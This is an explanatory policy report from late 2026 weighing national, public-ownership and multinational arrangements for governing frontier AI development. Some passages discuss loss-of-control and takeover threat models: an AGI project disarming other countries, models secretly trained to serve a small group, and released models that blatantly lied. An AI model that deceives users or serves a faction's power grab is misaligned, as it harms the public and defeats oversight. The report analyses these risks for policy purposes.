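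Critics who call this a cartel have a reasonable concern. Townhall points out that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up. Amodei's November plan partly answers them because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would set limits by law rather than by private agreement. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

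A legal limit on the pace of AI development needs a government willing to enforce it. When the heads of several labs backed a slower pace in September, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). State ownership would not have removed the obstacle of his refusal, because he would also have had authority over any federal lab.

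## The case for a single national project

Supporters of a single government-led project expect public rules for private labs to fail, either because the rules will come too late or because foreign spies will already have stolen the models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* deals with the role of the state.

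### Aschenbrenner's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Within a few years AI labs will build superintelligence, and a lead of months could decide a war.
2. Private labs cannot protect such a system against an all-out Chinese effort to steal it.
3. No chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful, and competition may push every lab to hurry through the most dangerous period.
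4. Events in that period will move too fast for ordinary regulation.
5. Only a government can supply the security, the chain of command and the coordination between labs that the situation requires.

The state should therefore take charge, and it will do so once officials understand the stakes.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that he is chiefly predicting a government project rather than recommending one. The prediction only requires officials to believe the first premise, even if it is false. The recommendation requires the premise to be true and a government project to do better than well-regulated companies. He admits that he isn't confident a government would handle the crisis competently. His own historical example is discouraging. Einstein wrote to the president about an atomic bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research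 funding, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner concludes that an early start matters, because securing and merging the labs would take a couple of years.

He thinks the need for security alone would justify the project. Researchers would work in secure government facilities under strict vetting and constant monitoring, and the state would physically guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) agrees that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. A government could also guard three or four labs without merging them, so the need for security is a stronger argument for state protection than for a single project.

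Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence under private command to a private nuclear arsenal. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain a government's use of its weapons, and nobody proposes rival corporate arsenals to add another check. The comparison works well for AI as a weapon but less well for AI as a general tool that millions of people use at work. Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian uses freely once the danger has passed, as Boeing built airliners after bombers.

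Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI mainly as a matter of national security is dangerous, and that Aschenbrenner gives too little thought to a pause or to international cooperation.

### How his forecasts look in late 2026

| Date | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
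|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Washington becomes alarmed and debates a Manhattan Project for AGI | Partly true |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | A government project begins, and its core researchers move to a secure site | No sign of a merger |
| 2027–28 | Labs train models on clusters that cost over $100 billion | Not yet due |
| 2028–29 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI | Not yet due |
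| 2030 | Superintelligence | Not yet due |

The first forecast has been fairly accurate. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, and the July break-in at Hugging Face came close to that. The director of national intelligence now leads a White House task force on AI. But the president has refused to slow the companies down, so the alarm is far from widespread.

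Government funding is further from Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, but both chambers have just refused $1.2 billion for the Genesis Mission's supercomputers. Private spending is closer to what he forecast. At $38 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch AI gives as a typical cost, Colossus 2 would cost about $36 billion, so a $100 billion cluster would have to be nearly three times as large.

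His central forecast is hard to test because he defines the project so loosely. He thinks outright nationalization is possible but expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture into which the labs merge more or less voluntarily. Several labs already have defence contracts, which a generous reader could call the beginning of such a project. However, the US government does not decide what the labs train, and it has only briefly, in June 2026, overruled a lab about who may use a model.

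### The commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission endorsed a similar idea. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

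The commission suggested that Congress give the executive branch money and the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also suggested that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority under a system that makes suppliers fill important government orders first. Neither measure would merge the labs or put an official in charge of them. Despite its name, the proposal would mainly have helped existing companies build faster, and it did not settle who would control what they built.

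The proposal found little immediate support in Washington. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported in February that the Trump administration and Congress both preferred a light touch, although politicians of both parties wanted to outcompete China. Nine months later, the Genesis Mission also invoked the Manhattan Project, but for a scientific research effort.

The idea returned to Congress in June 2026 in a more cautious form, as a proposed study rather than the programme the commission had asked Congress to establish and fund. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), proposed by a Republican congressman from North Carolina, would amend the annual defence bill to require the Pentagon to "assess the value" of a centralised, highly secure AGI project under its own leadership. Officials would examine the project's chain of command, size, location,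 staff and defences against spies. They would also have to define tiers of AGI and plan how to keep dangerous models from adversaries, perhaps borrowing from the rules that protect nuclear secrets.

### How a project would absorb or stop other developers

A national project could start as a government takeover of private labs, a new state lab or a partnership with companies, and later change form, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. A partnership set up to keep the American lead might become fully nationalised if the government later sought military dominance. The government could also back a single developer.

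Taking over the companies would bring in experienced teams and working models, but might drive some staff away. A new state lab would avoid a fight over property, but would start behind the companies and compete with them for the same people and chips. A partnership would keep the teams and might need the least new law, though the companies would have more room to resist. The choice would also affect the project's cost and legal powers.

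In all three cases the government would have to deal with developers outside the project. Barnett and Scher list several inducements: money, extra compute, better data, help with security, less bureaucracy and appeals to patriotism. The government could also compel companies, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. It could offer foreign developers and their governments access to its AI, or threaten them with sanctions. To stop developers who refused, it would need much the same tools as for a general halt to AI development, such as tracking advanced chips and restricting their use.

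With these tools, a project could be useful even to people who want AI development to stop. With only a few American developers left, the government would have fewer parties to coordinate. Barnett and Scher compare the project with light regulation and an internationally coordinated halt. They still reject it because it would rush towards systems that nobody knows how to control.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
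|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, which are the raters' judgements rather than measurements, a national project improves on light regulation only in reducing misuse, because fewer outsiders would get hold of dangerous models. It makes war and a bad lock-in more likely and does not remove the high risk of losing control. It could also fail in more ordinary ways, for instance if China overtook it or it ran short of compute.

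### One project instead of several

Barnett and Scher compare whole strategies, while Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, isolates the effect of the number of projects. They call development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the first large stage of training a general model. A government could do this by merging the labs or by closing all but the leader, but imposing strict rules on several labs would not count. Davidson and Hadshar use "Western" mostly to mean American.

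A single project would end competition between Western labs, though teams inside it might still race one another. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit may be modest, because regulation could also restrain several labs. Competition can even improve safety when labs examine rivals' models or publish safety research to look responsible. One reader replied that the labs had shared little safety research that was directly useful in products, and later pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers used them anyway. In what appears to be Davidson's answer, he agreed that this was some evidence against a race to the top. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were better than six.

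A merger of the American labs could either intensify or ease the race with China. A country with a longer lead has more room to slow down at a dangerous moment, so a merger that speeds up American work might later allow more caution. The extra speed would come mainly from pooled compute. On Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest American labs together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold that year, so a merger would give the leading lab the equivalent of roughly 11 months' growth at that rate. The gain would be substantial, but it would come only once, and some of the compute would still have to serve customers.

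Bureaucracy and fewer new ideas could cancel out that gain. China might also centralise its own work or try to obstruct the American project. Politicians who had set up a project to beat China might find it hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

### Security against theft

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. It would probably also get the government's best protection. But Davidson and Hadshar expect it to attract earlier and more serious attacks, because China would see from its creation how much importance the United States attached to AGI. It might also have more staff to monitor. In their example, three labs with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000, because the government adds staff to win.

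A reader argued that several labs are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, and only a 33% chance at each of three separate labs. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

With these invented figures, each of the three labs would have to keep its risk below about 21% to match the single project. The assumption that the labs' risks are independent is doubtful, because labs use some of the same software and suppliers. An attack that fails at one may well fail at the others, which would bring the combined risk below 70%.

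One of the essay's authors replied that security needs to be good enough, not the best that a single project could achieve, and expected the US government to be able to give two to five projects very strong protection. If centralisation does help, it probably helps more against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

### Concentration of power

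Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitor of similar ability, few outsiders could recognise wrongdoing by the project. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society might have to rely on much weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president and senior officials, who would not have to divide their limited attention among several labs. All this would make it easier for a small group to seize power, perhaps by secretly training the models to favour its interests.

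A carefully designed project could reduce these dangers. It might only pre-train models and test their safety, then share them with several companies to adapt and sell. The law could also bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. But these limits would be policies, which the people in charge could abandon more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Barnett and Scher are less sure that having several developers would spread power, because AI could still produce extreme inequality and people seeking power could use methods such as extortion.

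Davidson and Hadshar say the overall effect of centralisation is very unclear. Their tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because the added danger of concentrated power probably outweighs the uncertain gains in safety and security. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### Fewer gambles and slower progress

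The most serious reply is that each additional project adds another chance of a catastrophic mistake. One reader compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. If a single dangerous system could do irreversible harm, the world should draw as few balls as possible. If each project carried an independent 5% risk, five projects would carry a combined risk of about 23%, even if the labs were not racing.

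Davidson and Hadshar answered that one good lab might also make the others safer. It could find a reliable way to make AI safe, or show convincingly that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power. The reader assigned a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk to a shared safety method, but only a 30% chance to convincing evidence of power-seeking. The reply to the urn argument came with the caveat that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons that could end civilisation.

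The risks at different labs are also unlikely to be independent, since labs train models in similar ways and copy one another. A flaw in a common method would make a single project almost as dangerous as five. A single project would also take the risk again each time it trained a more capable model, so its caution between models would matter as well as the number of labs. The 2026 break-ins fit both views, since accidents at two labs suggest that more labs mean more accidents, but the related mistakes suggest a common cause.

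Another objection was that central management would greatly slow progress. A later comment credits this point to the safety researcher John Wentworth. Asked about the Manhattan Project, he replied that it had sped up work on the bomb because almost nobody in the West was working on it before. He thought fusion power was a better comparison. Many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s, but supporters of one very large and expensive design then won most of the government money, and progress slowed. Others blamed the slow progress on materials and electronics that did not yet exist, so the example doesn't prove that central management was the cause.

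Anyone who wants more time for safety research would welcome a slowdown, but it would undermine Aschenbrenner's hope of a clear lead over China. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that bureaucratic delay would help much with safety, since it could also slow safety work and make the project less competent. A deliberate pause would be more useful. A single project might be easier to pause because fewer people would have to agree, but if the state ran it, the president alone could refuse.

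### The premises that matter most

Aschenbrenner's prediction depends on governments responding to superintelligence by centralising its development. Davidson and Hadshar accept that a government would want to be heavily involved, but point out that it can do this through contracts and partnerships. Rising costs would not necessarily leave only one lab either. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. In 2026 the US government gained influence over several labs without merging any, which supports Davidson and Hadshar's view so far.

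His recommendation depends most on the assumptions that superintelligence is close and that it would be militarily decisive. If either is wrong, the government has more time for ordinary regulation and much less reason to accept the risks of a single project. Even if both are right, he has to show that the government could not protect and restrain several labs.

The case against centralisation depends heavily on which risks one fears most. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, and say that a high enough risk of AI takeover or weapons proliferation could outweigh their worries about concentrated power. They also assume that regulators can restrain several competing labs. The voluntary accord of September 2026 and Trump's refusal to slow development make that look less likely. But the same administration would run a national project, and Davidson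 and Hadshar note that either arrangement needs a competent government to work well.

The dispute over Claude supports the fear of concentrated power. Anthropic was able to reject the Pentagon's terms and go to court, but a project under direct state command would have had no separate company that could refuse.

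## The case for public ownership or public shares

Aschenbrenner wanted the state to take charge of frontier AI mainly for military reasons. Others want the public to own part or all of it so that citizens receive some of the income and have a say in how companies build and use AI. They include the left-wing Vermont senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and, at times, President Trump.

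Senator Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from other people's books, songs, code and conversations, so the public should share in the wealth. He compares AI to Alaska's oil, which funds a yearly dividend for every resident. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the comparison. He points out that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders's argument also doesn't settle how much companies owe or to whom, since people outside the United States wrote much of the material too.

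Shares in an AI company can be worth a great deal as soon as investors expect future profits, whereas a tax on profits raises nothing while the company makes losses. Shares can also carry votes. Taxes would, however, let the government raise money from AI without owning any of it. *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies.

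### From a 5% gift to a half share

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Altman privately suggested a government stake to Trump administration officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders announced his own plan. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* cites July reports that OpenAI would give the government 5% of its equity and that the other leading AI companies would put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Under Altman's version, the government would not get board seats. Chivers suggests that the gift could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration and head off public anger.

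Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea a partnership with the American public. A Reuters columnist reported that officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about giving up shares voluntarily. The returns could have gone to public purposes or to households. Trump seems not to have specified the size of the stakes or their voting rights.

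Senator Sanders introduced a much more demanding plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Each would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury half of every class of its stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares, but those shares would represent half as much of the company. The tax would apply again whenever the company issued more stock, so the Treasury's stake would not fall below half.

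A seven-member commission would cast the Treasury's votes and choose as many directors for each company as those votes allowed. The directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders writes that he expects the public to have as many board seats as the other owners and to be able to block harmful decisions.

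He also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but one clause of his bill makes that harder. It would bar the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinated their competitive conduct. A joint slowdown would probably count as coordination, so the commission might find it easier to restrain one lab than all of them.

Altman met the senator in June and told him that he supports public equity but not a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026).

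### What 5% and 50% of OpenAI would be worth

In November 2026 investors put new money into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The table uses that valuation and a US population of about 340 million. The yearly payment is 5% of the stake's value, the rate in the Sanders bill.

| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
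|---|---|---|
| Value | $62.5 billion | $625 billion |
| Value per person | About $184 | About $1,840 |
| Yearly payment per person | About $9 | About $92 |
| Votes, with ordinary shares | 5% | 50% |
| Votes, with non-voting shares | None | None |

A shareholder with 5% of the votes can rarely decide anything alone. With 50%, the government could block any decision that needed a majority, but if every owner voted, it would need some support from the others to pass one.

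A government that owns half of a company's ordinary shares can still be outvoted if other shares carry special voting rights. Anthropic's founders, for example, will have a narrow majority on general matters through such shares. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this problem by taking half of every class of shares, so Anthropic would presumably have to issue a second founders' share for the Treasury.

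Bernie Sanders expects his proposed fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That is consistent with an annual payout of 5% of the fund, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person. But a 50% stake in OpenAI would supply only about 9% of the fund, so much of the rest would probably come from the big companies that sell chips and run data centres.

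The source of the cash is less clear. Under the bill, payments depend on the market value of the shares, whether or not the companies pay dividends, and must not require the fund to sell shares. OpenAI has no profits to distribute. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Profitable companies would have to pay very large dividends, or Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

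### Intel and Sarvam AI

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, or about $20.50 a share. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and the rest from the Secure Enclave programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*. A Reuters columnist estimated that the stake was worth about $50 billion by June 2026. That was a very good return, but one company's share price during an AI boom is a poor guide to what other stakes would earn.

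The Intel stake is passive, according to UA.News' *Trump considers US government acquisition of stake in chipmaker Nvidia*, so it is closer to Altman's 5% than to Senator Sanders' 50%. The government can still pressure the company in other ways. Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive days before announcing the deal, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, by contrast, lets it veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in a lab could give the public some of the control Sanders wants without taking half the company.

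The Indian government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian AI company, in return for supporting it through the IndiaAI Mission, according to reports relayed in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). Kalash argues that the state can reasonably ask for a share if public computing power helps create a valuable company, and that this principle matters more than the size of the stake. This claim is narrower than the senator's because it depends on the state having helped the particular company. It would justify less in the United States, where the leading labs mostly use privately owned compute.

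### Turning failed labs into national laboratories

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), computer security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders call for full public ownership of the labs, but only if they fail as businesses. They think the labs could fail because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. Rivals also give away models that are only a few months behind.

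If investors gave up on the two companies, the government would take them over and split each in two. The research and product teams would become something like national laboratories, supervised by Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the computing side and run it like a water or electricity utility, with strict rules on prices. Researchers would earn civil service pay, and the public would not rescue investors.

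Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect public labs to publish more about their models, refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and stop trying to build AI that replaces people. They also expect public ownership to end the duplicated training runs of competing companies. Public ownership would change what the labs do far more than a public shareholding would, but it relies on Congress and the president wanting the same things. Several readers of Schneier's blog did not trust the current administration to run such labs for the public good. Others expected private buyers to purchase what was left of a failed lab, so the government would not need to step in.

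The plan's condition has not been met. OpenAI cut its fundraising target and postponed its public share sale, but its valuation rose by nearly half between March and November.

### What the polls show

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that comes close to asking who should run advanced AI. In March and April 2025, the researchers asked 2,000 US adults on RAND's survey panel about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of the other answers were for a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support. The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the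 list.

Support for public shares looks stronger. In a June 2026 Verasight poll of 1,690 adults, 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support fell only to 64% when the question linked the fund to Senator Sanders, TechRadar reports. The Next Web warns that people tend to support redistribution more in the abstract than in its details. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July survey in which 1,000 adults could choose any of seven policies. The most popular, at 39.9%, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend. People who want a payment may not care whether it comes from shares or from a tax.

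Other polls are about rules. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). But in a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 67% thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, "even if the government disagrees" (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). Many Americans seem to want the government to restrain the labs but still want the labs to be able to refuse its demands, which would be difficult if the government owned the labs.

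### Objections and replies

Critics fear that politicians would misuse their votes. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects that firms would win business through good relations with the White House, and that other directors would give way for fear of retaliation. The Sanders bill offers some protection. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, the commission would have to publish its votes, and the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. However, the president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. A party that held all three offices could choose every commissioner, including those from outside it.

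Taxpayers might also lose money. Senator Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would pay nothing for these shares, unlike its Intel shares, but the fund and its payments would still shrink. The government would also have a strong reason to rescue a failing lab in which it owned half the shares. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could approve other money for them.

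The tax could also make it harder for labs to raise capital. Suppose OpenAI sold new shares worth 1.2% of the company, roughly what it sold in November. Its existing owners' stake would normally fall from 100% to 98.8%. Under the bill, the Treasury's half never shrinks, so the existing owners' stake would fall from 50% to 48.8%, proportionally twice as large a loss.

DeHaven's main objection is that a government with shares in an AI company can't regulate it neutrally. The government also buys from the company, taxes it and may have to take it to court. Shares in Nvidia, for example, would give the government a financial interest in the chip exports that it restricts. Kalash would deal with this by putting any stake in a public fund separate from the officials who regulate or buy AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would have a narrow financial role. The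 companies would get no protection from competition law, liability or bankruptcy.

These limits would make political interference much less likely, but they would also remove the democratic control that Senator Sanders wants. They would not completely remove the conflict of interest either. A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay out about $3 billion a year at the bill's rate, too little to matter much to the federal budget. But if a public stake of half the industry paid every voter $1,000 a year, a regulator who delayed a profitable model could face many angry voters.

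### What had been agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, neither the US government nor any frontier lab had announced a deal for a public stake in a lab. The government held stakes in 41 other companies, by the Cato Institute's count. Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia but had not discussed it with the company, according to UA.News. The US also had no national wealth fund to hold such shares. Trump called for one in an executive order in February 2025, but DeHaven says only a law can create it.

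When Sanders introduced his bill, Roll Call (2026) noted that it had little chance in the Republican Congress. It will expire when that Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities, though Trump could veto it. DeHaven expects those majorities to investigate the government's existing stakes, and Democrats have asked what would stop such holdings from influencing regulators.

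## The case for a multinational project or a binding international agreement

A public stake in American labs would pay dividends to Americans, and an American national project would answer to the president. People in other countries would have little say in either, though advanced AI could affect them just as much. Some writers therefore want several governments to build frontier AI together, while others want a treaty that binds every country's labs without merging them.

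### Forethought's case for a coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, the world's government. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The people in charge of the project decide what the AGI values and whose orders it follows.
2. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, the project could gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. It might automate almost the whole economy, quickly raise an army and disarm other countries without a fight.
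3. Other governments would then keep only as much power as the project chose to leave them.

Forethought calls this speculative, and it would not happen if AI progress were slow or rivals soon caught up. A company is also less likely than a government to get that far, since its government could take it over first. But if the possibility is real, running an AGI project is a lot like running a state, and company boards were not designed for that. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Forethought therefore prefers a project led by several governments, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. The first arrangement should also expire after a fixed time, because AGI could help people design a better one later.

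Forethought's most controversial recommendation is to give control only to democracies. One reason is that the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy. Another is public support for authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters far more than going from there to all eight billion people. The first step does increase the number of people with power by a much larger factor, but stopping there would leave billions without a vote.

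### MacAskill's draft arrangement

The philosopher William MacAskill worked these principles into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its nine founding members would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is not a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later.

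| Holder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not clearly stated |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

Most decisions need only a simple majority, and the United States would have enough votes to make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which lab gets the contract, what values the AI should have, and when to deploy a model or release its weights.

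The founders together hold 67%, barely more than two-thirds, so if one of them with even half a per cent voted no, the rest would need support from outside the group. However, the draft treaty text mentions only the two-thirds of votes. If companies bought the last 23% and those shares did not count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or about 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. The allies' influence could therefore depend on the founders' separate agreement, which is missing from the text they would sign.

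The project would hire one or more labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than employ a large research staff of its own. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the labs would otherwise manage, and it would own the results. Members would let other developers train a model with more than 10^27 operations only if the project gave permission and the model could not do much to automate AI research. The largest training runs probably passed about a tenth of that threshold in 2025. Labs without a contract could therefore stay in business, though behind the frontier.

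Member countries would share the profits and could buy the best chips. Non-members that stopped frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to the models, some of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use the AI against their sovereignty. Non-members that continued frontier training would lose all AI-related trade.

MacAskill also proposes safeguards to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and every founder could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock a model. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he acknowledges that the United States might refuse to give other countries the power to shut down the data centres. A milder option would let each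 founder destroy only its own chips.

### How Intelsat shared power

The plan draws heavily on Intelsat, the organisation that owned the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set it up in 1964. Members invested in the system, received a return and paid to use the satellites. COMSAT, a private company that the US government created, managed the system and hired other firms to build the equipment.

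The founders allocated votes by expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic, so the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members diluted everyone's share, but together they could hold no more than 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least one European country. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%, exactly the share that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. If those three sided with the United States, Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

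Intelsat's founders reached agreement two years after Congress created COMSAT, and the satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The founders moved quickly partly because the group was small and partly because they postponed the hardest questions. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and COMSAT later lost its management role. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors had appeared and the Cold War had ended.

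This is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. The United States could have built the network alone, and its allies put little pressure on it to share. It shared control because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that mostly served rich countries. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" includes no obvious similar motive.

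The later renegotiation is also harder to copy. Everyone in 1964 expected America's technological lead to shrink, so the United States gave up influence it expected to lose anyway. A country with AGI might see its lead grow and refuse to renegotiate, and its partners would have little power to force it to. Armed forces could also run their own satellites for secret work, whereas an army and a hospital might use the same general-purpose AI model. But the United States needs its allies more than it did then, because it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips.

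### Four institutions that depend on chips

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, relies less on voting than on control of the chip supply. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and published in 2025, combines four institutions:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Labs tell their government before any training run above 10^26 operations. Later they might need approval to start training and again to release the model.
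2. **An International AI Agency.** It sets common standards, checks whether countries follow them and helps spread the benefits of AI.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency has found compliant.
4. **An allied public-private partnership.** The United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together, with first call on the newest chips.

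Each of the four makes another one work. The agency has nothing to inspect in a country without rules. Its verdict carries little weight unless a country that fails inspection loses something, and under the chip agreement that country loses its supply of chips. Stockpiling would not help for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. The partnership also needs the chip agreement to secure its chips, and governments might have to sign the agreement before they could join the partnership. The agency could then oversee the models that the partnership sent to licensed operators in member countries.

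Belfield doubts that allies would get formal votes. He expects the United States to consult them and then decide, though they could bargain before joining and threaten to leave later. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost but the United States gets the best access. The programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would start with a pilot and absorb other frontier developers gradually. Private training runs would stay legal, but chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, or even exclusively. Labs could join, train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Limiting chip sales would work well on a lab that buys from Nvidia, but Google designs most of its own chips, so governments would also have to control what TSMC makes for it.

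In 2024, Belfield could treat American regulation as already under way, but Trump has since revoked Biden's order, so the first of the four institutions is largely missing in the country with the most frontier labs. Belfield accepts that the whole plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant clusters unnecessary.

He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. Low feasibility can outweigh all the other rankings, because a project that never starts can't provide safety or legitimacy.

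### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants a binding agreement but no joint lab. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. The group estimates a 3% to 15% chance that it will happen, according to *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a column by the company TIMEWELL.

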